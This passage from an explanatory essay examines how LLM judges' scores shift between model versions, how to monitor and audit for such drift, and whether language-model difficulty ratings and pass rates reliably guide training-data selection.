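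Here $g_i$ is the judge's score minus the human score on the $i$-th rescored anchor, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\bar g$ is its average before monitoring began. The weight $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier results. If the judge becomes stricter, $g_i$ tends to fall below $\bar g$ and the product grows. A second product with the signs reversed detects leniency. If the judge hasn't changed, each product has an expected value of 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With ten products, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

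Ordinary significance tests don't have this property when repeated after every observation. On the same anchor scores, a rolling test at the 5% level raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Li then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This raised the average score on four of the five dimensions by 2% to 7% of the range. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, but after a median of 498 further responses. With 50 anchors and one rescored every twenty responses, it detected the change in four runs. Many individual scores can also change when the average shifts only slightly. The average helpfulness score rose by 6% of the range, yet 36% of the responses got a different score, although some of these would also have changed on a second call to the old judge.

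If a judge becomes stricter, its low scores can set off the alarm for worse data before it has rescored enough anchors to reveal the change. Li therefore waits for a fixed number of responses after such an alarm before concluding that the data got worse. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received a stricter prompt, a wait of 50 responses led to 29 wrong verdicts in 120 runs, and a wait of 300 led to 10. Waiting is reasonable for a product dashboard, but a developer who knows that an update is coming can instead rescore the whole anchor set before using the new version.

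Detecting a change doesn't require human scores. They stay the same when the judge is updated, so the old version's scores on the anchors would work equally well as a baseline. The developer does need human scores to tell which version is closer to the intended standard, but they can go out of date if that standard changes. Because Li's monitor pools all the anchors, it could easily miss a judge that has become stricter only about code.

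### Five version changes on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models on its 977 Portuguese essays. A positive shift means the newer model is more lenient.

| Change | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
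| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. They went in different directions, and the Sonnet line became more lenient at one step and much stricter at the next. The largest shift, 133 points, is equivalent to two-thirds of a scoring step on each of the five skills. A developer who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good batches would see scores drop by 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. All the models ran on one hosted platform, so a shift could come from the serving software as well as the model.

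Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity shifts while agreement with human markers stays the same. The data refuted this, as none of the pairs met the preregistered standard for unchanged agreement, and weighted kappa clearly changed in four of them.

The result depends on the statistic, however. Weighted kappa is sensitive to severity, so it mostly rose when the new version's average was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away. The two Llama models' averages are on opposite sides of the human average and about equally far from it, and kappa barely changed even though the scores fell by 71 points. No correlation changed by more than 0.03. A developer who monitored only correlation would have missed all five shifts, or taken Sonnet 4.6 for a slight improvement.

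Comparing the scores directly works better. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that rescores the same 20 essays with both versions, averages three calls per essay, and applies a paired t-test to the differences. It detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays, which gave a detection rate of 99%. The standard deviation of the score differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across version pairs. Even at 47 points, the standard error is 10.5 points with 20 essays, more than half the Opus shift, and 4.7 points with 100. A monitor based on weighted kappa detected the 133-point shift only 77% of the time with 20 essays, and it can't show whether the scores rose or fell.

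Preference judgments can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four releases of the MiniMax M2 model on three sets of response pairs. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. But two versions that are each right on 80% of pairs can disagree on as many as 40% of them.

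### Fewer acceptances, a similar ranking

Newer models show larger shifts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive model versions review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and rate them on the conference's scale of 1 to 4. If a 3 or 4 counts as an acceptance, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers, and Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. In both comparisons, the later model rejected every paper that the earlier one had rejected.

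The models' acceptance rates still differed widely when the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a smaller set of papers, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

The models also estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 other papers, the percentiles from the two Opus versions had a rank correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. If each version selected its own top 30%, the two selections would share about 12 of 17 papers. Top-k selection therefore avoids most of the effect of the change in acceptance rate, but switching versions would still replace more than a quarter of the selected papers. Random variation probably explains only part of that turnover, since two runs of the same Opus version correlated at 0.87 or more.

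Much of the shift came from the weaknesses the later version identified. Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had each Opus version rate both versions' critiques. On 79 papers, the total gap in acceptance was 51 points, and replacing the earlier critique with the later one accounted for 35 of them. When Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the weaknesses listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6. Opus 5.5 may review papers more thoroughly, and a correction for severity can't recover faults that the earlier version missed.

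### Moved origin, changed order, lost resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a new version can break a scale. They write the score that version $v$ gives to item $x$ as

$$s_v(x)=g_v\bigl(w_v\cdot z(x)+b_v\bigr)$$

where $z(x)$ lists the item's qualities, such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ is the weight on each quality, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ converts the total into a score.

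If the new model's scores differ from the old model's only by a constant offset, the items keep their order, and a single conversion can make the old scores comparable with the new ones.

Changing the relative weights of the criteria can change the order of the scores. Suppose proposal P has 5 for soundness and 3 for novelty, while Q has 3 and 5. A version of the rating model that weights the two equally gives both proposals a 4. A version that gives novelty three times the weight of soundness gives P a 3.5 and Q a 4.5. No conversion of the old scores can produce these new ones, because P and Q had the same old score.

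If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the scale loses resolution and almost everything gets the same score.

Zhang and Yang tested three updates of open-weight models on 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions with human reviews. Using open weights let them rule out hidden changes by a provider. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 clean ones and 12 with known flaws. The table covers the remaining proposals (220 for Qwen and Gemma, 300 for Mistral), and a positive shift again means more lenient ratings.

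| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average score (standard deviations) | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| Kendall's tau between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Turnover between two runs of one version (old, new) | 24%, 29% | 24%, 11% | 38%, 3% |
| Published excess over same-version turnover | 12 points | 35 points | 14 points |

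Zhang and Yang classify the change between versions of Qwen as mainly a shift in the scale's origin, the change in Gemma as a different rank order, and the change in Mistral as a loss of resolution. The newer Qwen and Mistral judges were more lenient, and Gemma's average shift could be chance. These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are always stricter.

The last row of the table doesn't follow from the two above it. Subtracting the average same-version turnover from the turnover between versions gives roughly 11, 22 and 39 points. With either set of figures, every update changed the selection more than random variation would, but how much more is uncertain for Gemma and Mistral.

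Mistral's turnover is especially hard to interpret, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score and tie-breaking filled most of the top 30%. The model still responded to the content of the proposals. It wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores. A developer who looked only at the average score would have concluded that the new version was more lenient and missed the loss of spread.

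Gemma 4 separated clean anchors from flawed ones much better than Gemma 3 did, and of the six models its scores best matched the human reviewers' ratings of soundness. High turnover therefore doesn't mean that the new selection is worse. The problem arises when a developer mixes the two models' scores.

### Why one correction failed for Gemma

Gemma's small average shift conceals large shifts in opposite directions. This table divides the proposals into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores.

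| Proposals | Qwen: shift | Gemma: shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | +0.23 | −0.80 |
| Middle third | +0.37 | +0.20 |
| Strongest third | +0.41 | +0.43 |

Adding 0.11 to all of Gemma 4's scores would restore the old average. But the weakest proposals would still be 0.69 standard deviations below their old scores, and the strongest would be 0.54 above theirs.

The change of sign could come from a judge using more of the scale, which would lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones without changing their order. Stretching the old scores would correct for that. Zhang and Yang tried this by fitting a straight line from old scores to new ones on the full set, but it reduced the standard deviation of the differences between versions only from 1.33 to 1.29 points. Random variation can't explain this failure for Gemma, because its differences were largely the same when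 both versions scored the proposals again (reliability 0.81). A straight line did little better for Qwen, but the reliability of Qwen's differences was only 0.25, so most of them were noise that no correction could remove.

Fitting the line to 24 anchors was worse. Gemma 3 had rated all of them between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope. The fitted line multiplied old scores by 2.5 and subtracted 11.67, so an old score of 4 would become −1.7. On the other proposals, this correction increased the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

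### Auditing a new version before using it

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on an anchor set. The developer asks these questions in order and stops at the first yes.

| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the scale lost resolution? | More than half of the scores are the same, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use the new version |
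| Has the order changed? | Kendall's tau between versions is lower than between repeated runs of either version | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
| Has the origin moved? | More than 10% of anchors change sides of the cutoff | Convert the scores using the anchors |

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds by convention after seeing most of the data, so the audit's success on the three open-weight updates is weak evidence that the audit works. The update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was a fairer test, because they had fixed the thresholds for resolution and for the cutoff before making any calls. GPT-5.5 rated the anchors 0.45 standard deviations more strictly but still separated clean proposals from flawed ones. Six of the 48 anchors (12.5%) crossed a cutoff of 6, so the audit recommended converting the scores.

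When both versions scored 220 other proposals, scores shifted by 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of the proposals crossed the cutoff. The conversion fitted to the anchors reduced that share to 19%. It could not improve a top-k list, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The audit had pointed to a useful action but badly underestimated the problem. One reason may be that half of the anchors were clearly clean or clearly flawed, so fewer were near the cutoff. Each version also scored each anchor three times, which made the anchor scores more stable.

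The question about order needs a stricter rule. On single calls, the two GPT versions' rankings of the anchors had a tau of 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of each version. By the table's current rule, the order had changed and the developer should have rescored everything. All three open-weight updates, including Qwen's, met the same condition. A condition that every update meets can't help a developer choose between actions, so the rule should require a minimum drop in tau. The developer could set that minimum based on how much turnover the project can tolerate.

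Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough for judges that still had good resolution, provided that the set included both clean and flawed examples. If two of 24 anchors change sides, the rate is 8%, and if three do, it is 12.5%, so a single example can decide whether the 10% trigger fires. They advise checking a larger sample when a result is close to a threshold. For Mistral, the separation between clean and flawed anchors was so close to 0.30 that only about half of the resampled anchor sets raised the flag. Mistral's share of identical scores was a much clearer warning.

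An audit's results apply only to the kind of material in its anchor set. When Zhang and Yang repeated the comparison on 48 pieces of code, half of them with bugs, Mistral's new version used the scale normally but was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient. Qwen, which had become clearly more lenient on proposals, showed no detectable shift on the code. A developer whose pool contains code, mathematics and conversation therefore needs anchors for each.

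## Do difficulty ratings measure difficulty?

Difficulty ratings are easier to check than quality ratings, because a person or a model can attempt the task, while a developer can usually check a quality rating only against other people's opinions. But many developers who want hard training examples just ask a language model how hard each task looks. When researchers have compared difficulty labels with the results of attempts, the match has often been weak or uneven.

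### Rated, observed and Rasch difficulty

Rated difficulty is a rater's judgment of how hard a task is, often from 1 to 10. Observed difficulty is how often a particular group of solvers fails the task. Rasch difficulty also comes from passes and failures, but it allows for the solvers' ability:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})}=\theta-b$$

Here $\theta$ is the solver's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty. Suppose three tasks have pass rates of 90%, 50% and 10% in a group whose members all have ability 0. Each task's difficulty is then the log-odds of failing it, or about −2.2, 0 and 2.2 logits. The last two columns show the pass rates the model predicts for stronger groups.

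| Task | Rasch difficulty | Pass rate at ability 0 | Pass rate at ability 1 | Pass rate at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.2 | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| B | 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| C | 2.2 | 10% | 23% | 45% |

As ability rises, every pass rate rises and the gap between A and B shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 10, but the Rasch difficulties stay the same. To recover them from the strongest group's results, an analyst has to know that this group is 2 logits better than the first, which requires the groups to have some solvers or tasks in common. An analyst who assumed an ability of 0 would get difficulties of −4.2, −2.0 and 0.2, which are correctly spaced but each 2 logits too low.

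The difficulties also stay the same only if the Rasch model holds, and it may not hold when solvers have different strengths. If a coding model finds one task easier than another and a mathematics model finds the reverse, no single order of difficulty is right for both. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) calls difficulty subjective for this reason. It also distinguishes a model's pass rate from success under a fixed rule, such as at least one correct answer in several attempts. A task with a 10% pass rate is hard by the first measure but fairly easy if one success in ten attempts is enough, because the chance of that is 65%.

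A rating prompt should therefore specify for whom the rater is judging difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rated each task once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. On the language-model scale, 10 meant very easy, whereas on most difficulty scales it means very hard. A developer who merges labels from different projects needs to check which end of each scale means hard, and for whom difficulty was rated.

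### Where do difficulty labels come from?

A single rating is the label that takes the least work to produce. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds open datasets for training reasoning models, had GPT-4o-mini rate questions from 1 to 10 and kept the highest-rated ones. The rubrics came from human contests in programming, mathematics and science. The programming rubric defines many levels by technique, with binary search at level 3 and segment trees, a more advanced data structure, at level 5.

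Other rubrics define difficulty more vaguely. In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of instructions by their complexity, their ambiguity and the depth of reasoning they require, so a badly worded request can count as difficult even if the task is simple.

Some developers average several ratings. For *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate every problem six times on a scale for competition mathematics, and kept problems in the pool if their average was at least 5. As with quality ratings, averaging repeated calls does not remove errors that GPT-4o makes every time.

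A pass rate records what a model did instead of what a rater expects. *DeepVision-103K* (2026), a dataset of mathematics problems with images, stores the share of a model's attempts at each problem that were correct. But a few attempts give only a rough estimate. Suppose a developer makes four attempts at each task and keeps tasks with a measured pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, much like the *Vela* filter described earlier. A task with a true pass rate of 90% has a 34% chance of being kept. With 64 attempts, the number that *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses for each question, the chance falls to about 1%.

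Running many attempts on every task is expensive, so Mirza and colleagues, whose selection pipeline also goes by the name LASER, trained a model to predict the outcome. They first had 18 language models, from 135 million parameters up to GPT-4o, attempt about 20,000 tasks. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and dropped every task on which all the models scored 0. For each task $i$ from dataset $D$, they then calculated

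$$d_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(s_{ij}-\bar s_{jD}\bigr)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $j$ on the task, $\bar s_{jD}$ is that model's average on the dataset, and $M$ is the number of models. A task is hard if the models do worse on it than they usually do on its dataset. Finally, Mirza and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict this value from the text, so that it could score new examples without any attempts.

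Subtracting the averages makes the label relative to the dataset. Suppose the models pass 85% of a set of school mathematics problems and 15% of a set of competition programming problems. A mathematics problem with an 85% pass rate and a programming problem with a 15% pass rate both get a $d_i$ of 0, although the programming problem is much harder for these models. This stops the scorer from simply learning that all programming is hard, but it also means that the score can't be used to compare difficulty across datasets. The label is also calculated by subtracting raw scores instead of log-odds, so it isn't a Rasch difficulty. A drop from 90% to 80% counts the same as a drop from 50% to 40%, although the first is twice as large in logits.

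### What do the training results show?

Guha and colleagues compared filters by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples from each and averaging its scores on eight benchmarks. For programming questions, filtering by rated difficulty gave the highest average, 43.0, but the second-best filter reached 42.2, and the difference could easily be chance. On the programming benchmarks alone, another filter did slightly better than rated difficulty, 28.8 to 27.7.

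The size of the gain over random selection is also uncertain. Guha and colleagues put it at 6% for programming. But in an earlier stage, an equal random sample from the same two question sources averaged 41.3, only 1.7 points below the difficulty filter. The two random baselines may have mixed the sources in different proportions.

For mathematics and science, a different filter worked best. It kept the questions to which a language model gave the longest answers. Answer length may indicate difficulty, but it may also reflect questions with many parts or answers that teach more. A filter can improve training without measuring difficulty, so these gains are weak evidence about what either score measures.

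*DeepMath-103K* offers even less evidence, because its developers didn't train on the same pool with and without the difficulty filter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset by reinforcement learning solved 20.4% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while the best rivals that started from the same model solved 15.6%. The rivals' datasets differed in sources and size as well as in difficulty. In a comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models, a rival scored 42.3% on the same competition and the model trained on DeepMath-103K scored 37.3%.

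He and colleagues also present the dataset as harder than several others, but they measured difficulty with the same kind of GPT-4o rating they had used to select the data. This comparison favours the selected data. Some problems were selected because GPT-4o overrated their difficulty, and it may overrate them again.

Filtering by observed difficulty can make training worse. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about text and images, estimated difficulty from a model's earlier attempts. Filtering by difficulty and removing very short examples both lowered the results, so the developers kept all 583,000 examples. They attribute the drop to less variety in the answers, but it could also come from having fewer training examples. The *OpenThoughts* comparison avoids this problem by keeping the number of examples fixed.

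### Do solvers fail the tasks that raters call hard?

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on tasks from a graduate economics exam. In a separate call, each model rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models correctly answered 66.6% of the tasks in the quarter they rated easiest and 38.1% in the quarter they rated hardest. Except on the very hardest tasks, the ratings had little relation to success. A developer who kept only the quarter rated hardest would get harder tasks on average, but the models could already solve many of them. Part of the accuracy gap between the quarters may reflect differences between models, because the quarters pool all the models' ratings.

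*Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments of programming problems with those of a simple statistical model trained on the problems' numerical and textual features. GPT-4o often overlooked the numerical cues and tended to choose categories that were too easy. A cutoff like the one in *DeepMath-103K* would reject too many problems if the rater had this bias.

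Human difficulty labels can also fail to match how hard questions are for models. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which an expert had labelled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to medium to hard for only three of the 12 models, all of which appear in this table. The last row is calculated from the published results.

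| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

The averages are almost identical, so the labels had no overall relationship with observed difficulty. The results for individual models are less certain. Only 64 questions were labelled hard, and Llama's 11-point rise is the largest among the 12 models, so some of it is probably luck. Pall suggests that the hard questions spelled out their steps, while many medium ones depended on a single subtle clause. If so, counting steps would miss what made questions hard for the models.

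In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara had two open-weight models assign 10,004 English sentences to the six levels of a common European scale for language learners, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced).

| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 3,345 | 2,899 | 3,230 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 635 | 1,626 | 4,014 | 3,293 | 436 | 0 |

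A developer who wanted advanced sentences, at C1 or above, would get 30 from one model and 436 from the other. Two experts had also rated the sentences. The published statistics suggest that a model's label differed from a given expert's on roughly half to two-thirds of them, although many of these differences may be only one level. Ehara compared the ratings with expert opinion, not learners' performance, so the results can't show which sentences learners would find hard. Ehara also warns that the method for predicting disagreements may not work for science and mathematics, where difficulty depends on more than language.

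Results from models that attempt the tasks may be a better guide to how hard people find them. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) built a difficulty index for programming exam problems from the share of AI models that failed (weighted 60%), the number of attempts (20%) and the running time of the code (20%). The index closely matched the students' results, with a rank correlation of −0.905 with their pass rate. But there were only eight problems, so the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to −0.98.

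A model may also hold information about difficulty that its ratings don't reflect. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a property from a model's internal activity, on 60 language models. The probes predicted human-based difficulty well, but were much worse at predicting difficulty estimates derived from language models. A developer would need access to the model's internals to use such a probe, and problems of known difficulty to train it.

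### What else can make a task look hard?

Length may confound difficulty ratings. Mirza and colleagues found that DEITA's complexity scores rise strongly with input length, while their own scorer's do not. DEITA's scorer may be using length as a shortcut, but longer instructions also often contain more requirements and may really be harder. A developer could test for the shortcut by adding text that doesn't change the task to a sample of instructions and rescoring them.

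Extra text can also change observed difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* inserted a red herring into each exam task. Accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the tasks the models had rated easiest but by only 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest, which narrowed the accuracy gap between the two groups from 28.5 points to 17.0. A rating of the original wording would be a poor guide to the difficulty of the altered task.

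Topic also confounds difficulty ratings, especially when a rubric defines difficulty by technique. A routine question could get a 5 under the programming rubric in *OpenThoughts* because it mentions segment trees. In *DeepMath-103K*, one sample problem rated 8 asks for the integral of a vector field around an ellipse that encloses a point where the field is undefined. Such integrals are common exercises in university calculus, but the upper levels of the scale describe olympiad problems.

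Models can also be weak on particular topics. *PerfArena* (2026) tested 13 models on problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. GPT-5.4-mini's accept rate was 73% on problems LeetCode labels hard but 24% on number theory, so a developer could learn more about this model's failures from the topic than from the difficulty label.

Faulty questions are a bigger problem for pass rates. If a question has a wrong reference answer, nearly every good solver will fail it. Suppose 3% of the questions in a pool have wrong reference answers and a developer keeps the 10% with the lowest pass rates. If all the faulty questions are in that 10%, they make up 30% of the selected data.

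*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) defines difficulty as the chance that a solver fails a question, given that the question is valid. One AI agent checks whether the question is clear, coherent and fair before another attempts it. The check helps only if the first agent can recognize faults in questions that may be too hard for it to solve.

The simpler rule in Mirza and colleagues' pipeline, which drops a task if all 18 models fail it, removes many faulty tasks but also any sound ones that are too hard for every model. *DeepMath-103K* uses a stricter rule, keeping a problem only if three solutions from DeepSeek-R1 reached the same final answer and that answer matched the source's, where the source gave one. GPT-4o had rated the remaining problems as hard, but DeepSeek-R1 had given the accepted answer to each of them all three times. They could still be hard for the smaller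 models that trained on them.

Strict marking can make easy tasks look hard. Mirza and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored lower than some small open models on parts of their data because it gave correct answers in a format that the marking software didn't recognize. In Pall's study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under strict text matching, but a judge model accepted 93 of the 99 answers that the strict rule had marked wrong on three of the four task types. The judge also makes mistakes, but the result shows that a pass rate can depend heavily on the marking rule. Pall also blames the marking for the steady fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores from easy to hard questions, which leaves only two models whose scores clearly followed the difficulty labels.

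### Why difficulty labels age

LeetCode's labels still describe what is hard for people, but they no longer separate tasks well for the best models. These are some of the accept rates from *PerfArena*, which used 33 problems at each level and seven programming languages.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
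| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Eleven of the 13 models had an accept rate of at least 90% at every difficulty level. A developer who wanted to challenge GPT-6 Astra would gain almost nothing by choosing problems labeled "hard". Its results are also of little use for estimating Rasch difficulty, because they show only that nearly all the tasks are well below its ability.

Pass rates go out of date even faster, because they describe one model at one stage of training. A developer who keeps tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80% keeps those within about 1.4 logits of the model's ability. If training raises that ability from 0 to 2, the pass rate for task B in the first table rises from 50% to 88%, which is above the range, while the rate for task C rises from 10% to 45%, which is within it.

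With Rasch difficulties, the developer could estimate the model's new ability from a sample of tasks and calculate its pass rates on the other tasks without rerunning them. This works only if the training multiplied the odds of success by the same factor on every task. A model trained mostly on code will probably improve more on code than on chemistry, so the developer would need a separate ability estimate for each subject.

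A task can also become easy because its answer has entered the training data. *DeepMath-103K* reports finding matches in its raw data for 90% of the test problems in AIME 2024. That figure may be too high, since one published match pairs two different problems about counting paths through a grid. But a model that has memorized the answer to a hard task will pass it, and its pass rate will then be a poor guide to how it does on similar tasks.

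*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* found that as a model improved through reinforcement learning, human-based difficulty became easier to recover from its internal activity, while difficulty derived from language models became harder to recover. The paper concludes that automated difficulty estimates become less well aligned as models improve. A human-based scale may therefore be a more stable way to order tasks, but the developer still needs to run the current model on them to find out which ones it fails.

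## How do rating errors change which data are selected?

A rating error affects training only if it changes which examples the developer keeps, and an error that is harmless under one selection rule can be serious under another. As a simplified example, suppose true quality in a pool of examples is normally distributed, and a rater's scores match it perfectly except for one kind of error. Quality and severity are both in standard deviations, and average quality is 0.

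### Constant severity

Suppose the developer has set a cutoff that 10% of the pool would pass with an accurate rater.

| Rater | Share of the pool that passes | Average true quality of those examples |
|---|---|---|
| Too lenient by 0.5 | 21.7% | 1.35 |
| Accurate | 10.0% | 1.75 |
| Too strict by 0.5 | 3.7% | 2.18 |

With a fixed score cutoff, a strict rater produces a smaller dataset of higher average quality, so the harm depends on how much data the developer needs. If one rater scores all the examples and the developer keeps the top k, severity doesn't change the selection unless the rater is so lenient that it gives a 5 to examples that deserve a 4, which creates ties at the top of the scale.

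When the same rater scores both responses in a preference pair, its severity doesn't affect the gap between the scores. Severity still matters if the selection rule also sets a minimum score. The LLM-jp-4 filter requires the better response to score above 6, so it would accept a pair scored 7 and 4 but reject the same pair if a rater one point stricter scored it 6 and 3.

### Two raters, or two topics

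Top-k selection no longer protects against severity when two raters each score half of the pool. In this table, the two halves are equally good and the developer keeps the top 10% of the combined list.

| Difference between the raters | Larger share of the selection | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.75 |
| One is stricter by 0.5 | 71%, from the lenient rater's half | 1.70 |
| One is stricter by 1 | 87%, from the lenient rater's half | 1.59 |
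| Same average, but one spreads its scores half as widely | 86%, from the wider-spread rater's half | 1.60 |

A severity gap of 0.5 lowers average quality only slightly, but it gives the half of the pool scored by the lenient rater more than twice as many places as the other half. This matters most when the halves differ in content. If the lenient rater scored the conversations and the strict one scored the code, as could easily happen with raters A and B from the Rasch example, the selection would contain too little code. Updating the rating model partway through a dataset has the same effect.

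The last row shows that matching the raters' averages isn't enough. A rater with a central tendency gives few very high scores, so few of its examples reach the top of a combined list.

A single rater can cause the same imbalance if its severity varies by topic. Suppose half of the pool is code and half is conversation, and the rater is stricter on code by 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as for two raters, so code makes up 29% of the top 10%. A fixed cutoff produces a similar imbalance. If 10% of the conversations pass, only 3.7% of the code does, so code makes up 27% of the selected examples.

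### Ties and halo

Suppose a developer wants the best 1,000 of 10,000 examples, and the rater gives 3,000 of them a 5. Even if those 3,000 are the best in the pool, choosing 1,000 of them at random gives an average true quality of 1.16, compared with 1.75 for the best 1,000. Taking the first 1,000 in file order could fill the dataset with examples from whichever source comes first.

Halo weakens rules that combine several scores. If accuracy and style are unrelated, and 30% of examples deserve a 5 on each, a filter that requires a 5 on both should keep 9% of examples. If the rater bases both scores on one overall impression, and still gives 30% of examples a 5, the filter will keep 30%, over three times as many as it should.

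### How much does an imperfect score raise quality?

Real scores also contain random inconsistency and disagreements about particular examples. Both lower the correlation between score and true quality, and animal breeders have a formula for the cost. If $\rho$ is the correlation and the developer keeps the top share $p$ of the pool, the average true quality of the selected examples is

$$\bar q=i\rho,\qquad i=\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

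Here $z$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share $p$ above it, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve there. The selection intensity $i$ is the average score of the selected examples in standard deviations. For the top 10%, $z$ is 1.282 and $i$ is 1.755. Regression to the mean explains the other factor, because examples that score one standard deviation above average have a true quality only $\rho$ standard deviations above average.

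The essay audit gives some plausible correlations. The square root of a generalizability coefficient estimates how closely scores would correlate with the average of an unlimited panel of similar raters.

| Scores | Correlation | Average quality of the top 10% | Share truly in the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three models (coefficient 0.88) | 0.94 | 1.65 | 76% |
| One model (coefficient 0.72) | 0.85 | 1.49 | 62% |
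| One model, compared with human scores | 0.50 | 0.88 | 32% |

Random selection would give an average quality of 0, so even a correlation of 0.50 between ratings and quality helps. But a stricter cutoff can't easily make up for a poor rater. Keeping the top 1% at a correlation of 0.50 gives an average quality of 1.33, which is lower than the average from keeping the top 10% at a correlation of 0.85.

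The first two rows are optimistic because errors that all the models share count as true quality. The last row is somewhat pessimistic because human scores contain errors too. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation with what they measure would be 0.60 and the average quality 1.05.

The formula assumes a large pool, normally distributed scores without ties, and a straight-line relationship between score and expected quality. The last assumption is doubtful at the top of the scale, where many judges have trouble separating good examples from excellent ones. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring examples would then gain less than the formula predicts.

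### How DS2 corrects scores

Pang and colleagues used a method named DS2 to try to correct rating errors before selecting data. Their pool contained about 300,000 examples from five instruction datasets. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each rated every example from 1 to 10 for rarity, complexity, informativeness and overall quality. The prompt told the models to spread their scores out. The researchers then merged overall ratings of 1 to 4 into a score of 0, and ratings of 9 and 10 into a 5. Most of the merged scores from Llama and Mistral were still 3s.

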